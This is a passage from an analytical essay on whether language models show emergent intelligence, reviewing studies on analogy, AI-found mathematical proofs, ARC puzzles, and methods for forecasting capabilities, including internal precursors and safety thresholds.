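Kilov's first evidence is that people are bad at using analogies unprompted. He describes experiments by Gick and Holyoak (1980), who asked participants how to destroy a stomach tumour with radiation without harming the healthy tissue around it. The answer is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour. Participants had read a story with the same structure, in which a general captures a fortress by sending small groups down several mined roads, because a large force would set off the mines. When nobody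 told them the story was relevant, 3 of 15 found the solution, and perhaps only one of those had noticed the analogy. When participants in other experiments in the series were told to use the story as a hint, all of them solved the problem in one experiment and 76% gave at least a partial solution in another.

Experts seem to do better, but Kilov collects many studies in which their skill is brittle. Chase and Simon (1973) found that chess experts' superior memory for positions largely disappears when the pieces are arranged at random. Sternberg and Frensch (1992) made arbitrary changes to the rules of bridge, and the more expert the players were, the harder they found it to adapt. This is hard to explain if expertise consists mainly of flexible general principles. Kilov argues that experts seem to do better because they have met so many variations that a situation which looks new to an observer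 is familiar to them.

Kilov extends the argument to scientific discovery. A scientist's most influential paper can fall anywhere in the sequence of their work, which he takes as evidence that breakthroughs come from making many attempts and keeping the few that succeed. He may be right about how often good ideas arrive, but that has little bearing on their content, because a unifying law explains just as much if a physicist stumbles on it after thirty failures.

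Kilov concludes that an "archipelago of experts" would be generally intelligent. He imagines millions of specialised modules that share no principles, such as one that diagnoses retinal diseases and another that parses legal documents. He argues that if we count narrow expertise as intelligence in a surgeon or a chess player, then to be consistent we must also count it in a machine.

Kilov is right that the paper idealises people. It compares the best of human science with the ordinary workings of a language model, but few people ever discover anything like the inverse square law. His archipelago argument is less convincing. A bridge expert who struggles with altered rules can still learn a different card game from a page of instructions, and the paper's definition of intelligence includes learning quickly as well as performing well. A collection of finished modules, however large, might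 be unable to learn that way.

Kilov also grants that the inverse square law and similar unifications are cases of emergent intelligence, so the disagreement is largely about how common they are. Gick and Holyoak's results support the paper's position as much as his. Most participants had the story in memory but didn't use it, yet a brief hint was enough for most people to apply it, which fits the paper's view of what instruction can do. But in a study by Novick and Holyoak (1991), only 50 to 68% of students transferred a mathematical method to a new problem, even after a hint that told them exactly which numbers corresponded.

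Mitchell accepts part of this picture. In a March interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she agreed that human intelligence is often not very general, and said that what generality people have comes more from their social embedding than from their individual intelligence. She still did not think language models had the world models and capacity for analogy needed to deal with novelty. Her remark about social embedding complicates the example of the mathematician, since most of the compact ideas a mathematician reuses came from other people.

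### Proofs and puzzles

Language models have since been used for much harder mathematics than three-digit addition. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A 76,000-line version followed five days later, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

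The proof's 17 million lines are weak evidence of "more with more", because the length fell by a factor of more than 200 in five days while the theorem stayed the same. A Lean proof has to include steps that a mathematician would skip, along with any background theory missing from Lean's library. A proof can also be misleadingly short, because a single line can make the computer check a million cases. We can't tell from either line count how many ideas the proof contains or whether they are useful elsewhere.

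A better test is whether mathematicians can apply a concept from the proof to distant problems with little change. The proof does cover the generalised hypothesis for the family of Dirichlet L-functions, but these are closely related to the function in Riemann's conjecture. Even if the proof contains a powerful unifying idea, it may not be Claude's, since Alpöge describes guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

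Two months earlier, Terence Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of mathematics, understanding. This agrees with the Santa Fe paper's distinction between capability and intelligence, but it doesn't support the paper's verdict on language models, because the medallists were concerned with what mathematicians gain from a proof. A machine could understand its own proof perfectly without helping them understand it. The Santa Fe Institute's *Proofs and reasons*, a report on an October 2026 meeting, points out that mathematicians must work to understand a solution whether a person or a machine found it.

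In Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* (2026), David Krakauer and Christopher Kempes argue that technology is largely about optimising performance on a task, while science often pursues understanding. They note that more people play chess now than before computers became unbeatable at it. Their argument is a good reason for people to keep doing science, but it isn't evidence about what happens inside a machine.

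Puzzles designed to test abstraction bear on the paper's claim more directly. In ARC-AGI, a benchmark based on François Chollet's work, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Cost matters as well as accuracy, because *Large Language Models and Emergence* defines intelligence partly by economy. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026), built a system with no neural network that searches for short programs to reproduce the examples. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in the second version of the benchmark, at $0.000035 per puzzle. They report that this is less than a five-thousandth of the cost of the leading 2025 contest entries, which had similar scores but on a different, private set of puzzles.

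This system finds compact rules using almost no resources, but it fails on six puzzles out of seven. Emergent intelligence requires both economy and breadth, and "Large Language Models and Emergence" gives no way to compare a narrow solver that uses few resources with a broad one that uses many.

A solver can also get the right grid from the wrong rule. Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues tested for this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), using ConceptARC, a set of similar puzzles built around simple concepts such as inside and outside. They asked models for the rule as well as the answer. Some models matched human accuracy when given the grids as text, but the best models' rules captured the intended concept far less often than people's did and often relied on surface features. Accuracy dropped sharply when the grids were given as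 images, although the models often stated a suitable rule but failed to apply it.

Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts in one format and may have understated it in the other. This is some of the best support for the authors' view that a score is not enough. However, the models are now more than a year old, and a stated rule may not be the one the model used.

By August 2026 Mitchell was putting more weight on the problem of measurement. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) reports her argument that researchers lack adequate methods for measuring machine cognition and could adapt those that psychologists use with babies and animals. Inadequate methods can't show whether language models have emergent intelligence. The 2025 paper's description of such intelligence as "an unproven feature" of language models therefore fits the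 evidence better than its further claim that there is little reason to expect it.

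## What the three views imply for forecasting capabilities

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell do not offer a method for forecasting what future models will be able to do. They say no theory yet separates the tasks a model can master just by getting larger ("more is more") from those that need a qualitative change inside the network ("more is different"). Forecasters have to infer any advice from the paper's definition of emergence, whereas the two earlier views offer it more directly.

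If Wei and colleagues are right that some abilities appear abruptly, extrapolating from small models will miss them. A score at the level of guessing doesn't show how far away the threshold is, so developers have to train the larger model and test it widely, including for abilities they don't expect.

If the jumps are a mirage, developers should use a continuous metric and enough test items to detect low accuracy. A model whose true accuracy is 0.2% needs about 1,500 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one right. Forecasters can then extrapolate the continuous metric and convert the result back into accuracy, although the conversion magnifies errors. For a five-token answer, if they predict that each token has a 90% chance of being right when the true chance is 80%, they will forecast 59% accuracy instead of 33%.

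If the paper is right, forecasters cannot tell whether a network has reorganised internally from whether its performance rises smoothly or jumps. Two models with the same score, such as one that looks up sums in a table and one that carries digits, can differ in what they will be able to do later. This suggests that forecasters should measure a network's internal workings as well as its performance.

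### Forecasts from performance

One early idea was to extrapolate from loss instead of size. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on 12 benchmarks, whatever their size. On eight of them, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four (two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems), models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2.

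Scaling laws predict loss well, so a developer who knows this threshold can estimate when a planned model will cross it. But the threshold is hard to find before any model has crossed it. Twenty-eight of the models, each trained on no more than 500 billion tokens, stayed close to chance on all four benchmarks, and their scores did not indicate how models would perform with longer training.

Du and colleagues also found a problem with continuous metrics. The Brier score on exam questions improved even before the threshold, but they point out that this need not mean the model was getting better at the task. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in one option at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, which is better because lower is better, but it is no more likely to pick the right answer.

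Loss is also a poor guide to ability when the training data change. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) trained existing models further on Basque. They trained one version of each model only on Basque text and the other on a mix that was one-fifth English. They then measured perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on new Basque text and accuracy on Basque multiple-choice questions.

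| Model (parameters) | Perplexity with English | Perplexity without | Accuracy with English | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 3.35 | 3.58 | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 1.73 | 1.82 | 55.8% | 54.8% |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion) | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |

When trained on Basque without English, the larger Llama 2 model predicted Basque text slightly better but did 7 percentage points worse on the questions. Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to in-context learning, which they tested with puzzles that contain no words. For example, after "85, 24, 63: 85" and two similar lines, the model has to work out that the answer is the largest number. When they trained the smaller Llama 2 on Basque alone, its score on these puzzles fell almost to zero within the first few steps. The gap in accuracy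 on Basque questions became clear only around step 3,000 of 10,000, and the problem never showed up in the Basque perplexity.

The right test therefore gave an early warning, but someone had to think of running it. The weights gave a warning too, since they changed more in the first ten steps of the run without English than in the whole run with English.

Loss itself is hard to extrapolate very far. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with 268 million. They could not estimate a law reliably when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings (such as the learning rate) at each model size. With 256 combinations, the predictions were accurate. But when they fitted the law to different samples of runs, the fits agreed near the data and diverged at much larger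 scales, mainly because the fits gave very different estimates of the loss that would remain however large the model became.

Task scores are even harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell. On the other 28, performance got worse, rose and fell, jumped, was very noisy or showed no trend. Sudden jumps are therefore only one of several reasons forecasts fail.

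An experiment's setup can also change the apparent trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another, which used different models and more answer choices. Another benchmark seemed to show no trend only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might make task scores more predictable.

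Continuous metrics have worked well for the narrower problem of choosing between sets of training data. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. For every pair of datasets, they used small models to predict which would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. When they measured the probability that small models gave to correct answers, they picked the right dataset more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two programming benchmarks. These predictions took 0.01% of the computation needed to train the larger model.

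These predictions only rank the datasets, so a developer could correctly predict that one dataset will produce a model that is better at programming without knowing whether either model will write a working program. Still, the programming results are good evidence for the mirage critique's advice, because the small models' accuracy on those benchmarks was almost useless for choosing a dataset. The advice worked less well on two mathematics benchmarks, where neither metric did much better than guessing. Magnusson and colleagues found that the small models' probabilities on those benchmarks predicted which large model would give the correct answers a higher probability, but not which would solve more problems.

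Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, extended this approach to longer answers. They gave a model a worked solution from an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and measured how well it predicted each token. One of their 80 metrics is how often the expert's next token is among the model's five most likely predictions. A model that can't solve a problem may still predict many of the right steps. They combined these metrics to rank 18 models on difficult reasoning benchmarks that they had not used to choose the combination. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81 (1 is a perfect match), compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text.

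Patel and colleagues also predicted the final scores of a 7-billion-parameter model on ten easier benchmarks from the first eighteenth of its training. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts based on loss and 5.5 for forecasts based on computation. This is closer to what a safety forecaster needs, but it comes from a single training run, and their method beat both alternatives on only five of the ten benchmarks. On one of the others, their method was off by 6.9 points, while the forecast based on computation was almost exactly right.

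Forecasters can instead ask what the best models of a given scale can do. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used results from thousands of models to estimate, for each amount of training computation, a score that 98% of models should not exceed. They fitted this limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models that did not exceed the limit was within two percentage points of 98%, so no more than about 4% beat it. This shows that the performance developers can get from a given amount of computation was fairly stable from one period to the next. But the limit was tested only at amounts of computation that the earlier models had already covered, so the result doesn't show what happens at larger scales.

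Mathematics was the main exception. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach on hard competition problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in their data. On a benchmark of professional knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. A forecast based on scale alone would have missed these gains, because model size is the same in each comparison. They must have come from better data and training methods, or from developers training more directly for the tests.

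### Forecasts from inside the network

An internal precursor is a measurable structure that forms in a network before the ability it supports becomes visible. The best-known example comes from *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), in which Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues trained several copies of BERT, a network that fills in missing words. They tracked its attention heads, the components that determine which other words the network uses when it processes a given word. Some heads come to specialise in grammatical links, such as that between a noun and its adjective.

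This specialisation appeared abruptly, at the start of a steep drop in loss. The network began to do well on a test of telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones only afterwards. To check whether this sequence was a coincidence, the researchers trained other copies with a penalty for attending to grammatically linked words. Those copies never acquired the more complex grammatical abilities. The sudden changes in the normal copies also persisted under continuous metrics.

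This is an imperfect example of emergence through scaling because only the amount of training increased, not the size of the network. The structure is also limited as a forecasting tool, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between measures of the structure and the network's abilities across runs with different seeds. Its appearance is a sign that grammatical ability is coming, but measuring its strength does not help predict how good that ability will be.

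Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, went further and tested whether an internal precursor could forecast induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, a model that has read "Ada Lovelace" once can predict "Lovelace" the next time it reaches "Ada". This takes two steps. One attention head, the previous-token head, records which token came before each token. A second head then finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. The previous-token head forms first during training.

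Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language, varying only the seed. Induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The networks acquired induction in almost the same order as they formed a previous-token head (rank correlation 0.977). The head's formation gave a median warning of 975 steps, or about 15% of training. A rule based on loss ranked the runs equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the change was already happening.

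The number of steps between the precursor and the ability depended on the training settings, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. Howe found that a ratio worked better, with induction appearing at about 1.19 times the step at which the precursor formed. For example, if the precursor forms at step 5,000, the forecast is step 5,950, with a range from 5,550 to 6,800. Howe fixed this rule in advance and tested it at a new learning rate, and induction appeared within the forecast range in all five runs.

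Howe also checked for false alarms, using networks that could not learn induction because their training text contained no repetition. In the original language, the precursor, a previous-token head, never formed in these networks. Howe then designed a language in which this head is useful for another reason, and it formed in all ten networks that could not learn induction. Combining the internal signal with an early behavioural one removed these false alarms. This supports using internal measurements to supplement performance measurements rather than replace them.

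Neither Howe nor Chen and colleagues tested whether the weights add any predictive information once the internal structure is known. Krakauer and colleagues would require that they add none. A structure can therefore be useful for forecasting without meeting the paper's standard for emergence. A larger limitation is that Howe knew which precursor to look for from years of research on induction. Howe's networks also had only two layers, and the public models in which the precursor also came first had at most about a billion parameters.

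The warning also comes after training has begun. If an ability appeared on day 60 of a training run, the developer would have about nine days' notice, based on Howe's ratio. That may be enough time to pause the run or prepare safeguards, but it doesn't help the developer decide whether to start the run.

### The general trend and the surge in mathematics

Recent progress in mathematics shows how little a general trend can reveal about a particular ability. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. According to *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, ahead of the trend and five points above the previous record. Five points is about four months of progress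 at the earlier rate.

The change in mathematics was far larger. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, which djbinder posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2026, counted how many of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, while the earlier record for a whole year was four.

A steady rise in general ability could have produced this surge. Suppose, for illustration, that two famous problems require an index score between 155 and 162, and thirty require a score between 162 and 169. If the best score starts at 155 and rises seven points every six months, models will solve two problems in the first half-year and thirty in the next. This is the mirage critique's argument on a larger scale, since counting each problem as either solved or unsolved doesn't register partial progress.

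Still, no one could have predicted the surge from the trend. A forecaster would have needed to know where the problems lay on the scale, and there was no good way to place problems that no model had solved. The number of solutions also depends on how much computation and expert time companies devote to famous problems, which the index does not measure. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggested that mathematics might improve faster than other abilities, but they concerned competition problems with known answers.

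The method of Patel and colleagues would not have worked directly either, because an open problem has no expert solution to compare with. Forecasters could try it on proofs published after the models' training data were collected, and see whether successive models predict the steps better. That might show whether models are getting closer to doing research mathematics, but not when they will solve a particular problem. The surge by itself also does not show that anything reorganised inside the models.

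### Safety thresholds

Sudden improvements are a practical problem for developers who set safety thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they commit to stronger protection. To be useful, tests have to show that a model is approaching a threshold before it gets there.

In November 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its higher biology threshold, which concerns novel chemical or biological weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance. The evidence on forecasting gives good reason to share his doubt. A test can correctly show that the current model lacks an ability without showing much about the next model.

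Continuous metrics could help with parts of the task that have known answers. But partial progress toward a novel weapon, like progress on an open problem in mathematics, can't be measured against an existing solution. Internal precursors might give earlier warning, but Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor. Developers of the largest models also can't train 30 copies to learn how long the warning lasts. To measure false alarms, they would need models known to be incapable of acquiring the ability, and they have none. Howe considers a collection of such models the most useful thing developers could take from the study.

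Until forecasts improve, developers can test models often during training and strengthen safeguards well before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The safety margin they need depends on how much a model could improve between tests, and nobody can yet reliably estimate that for a dangerous ability that no model has shown.
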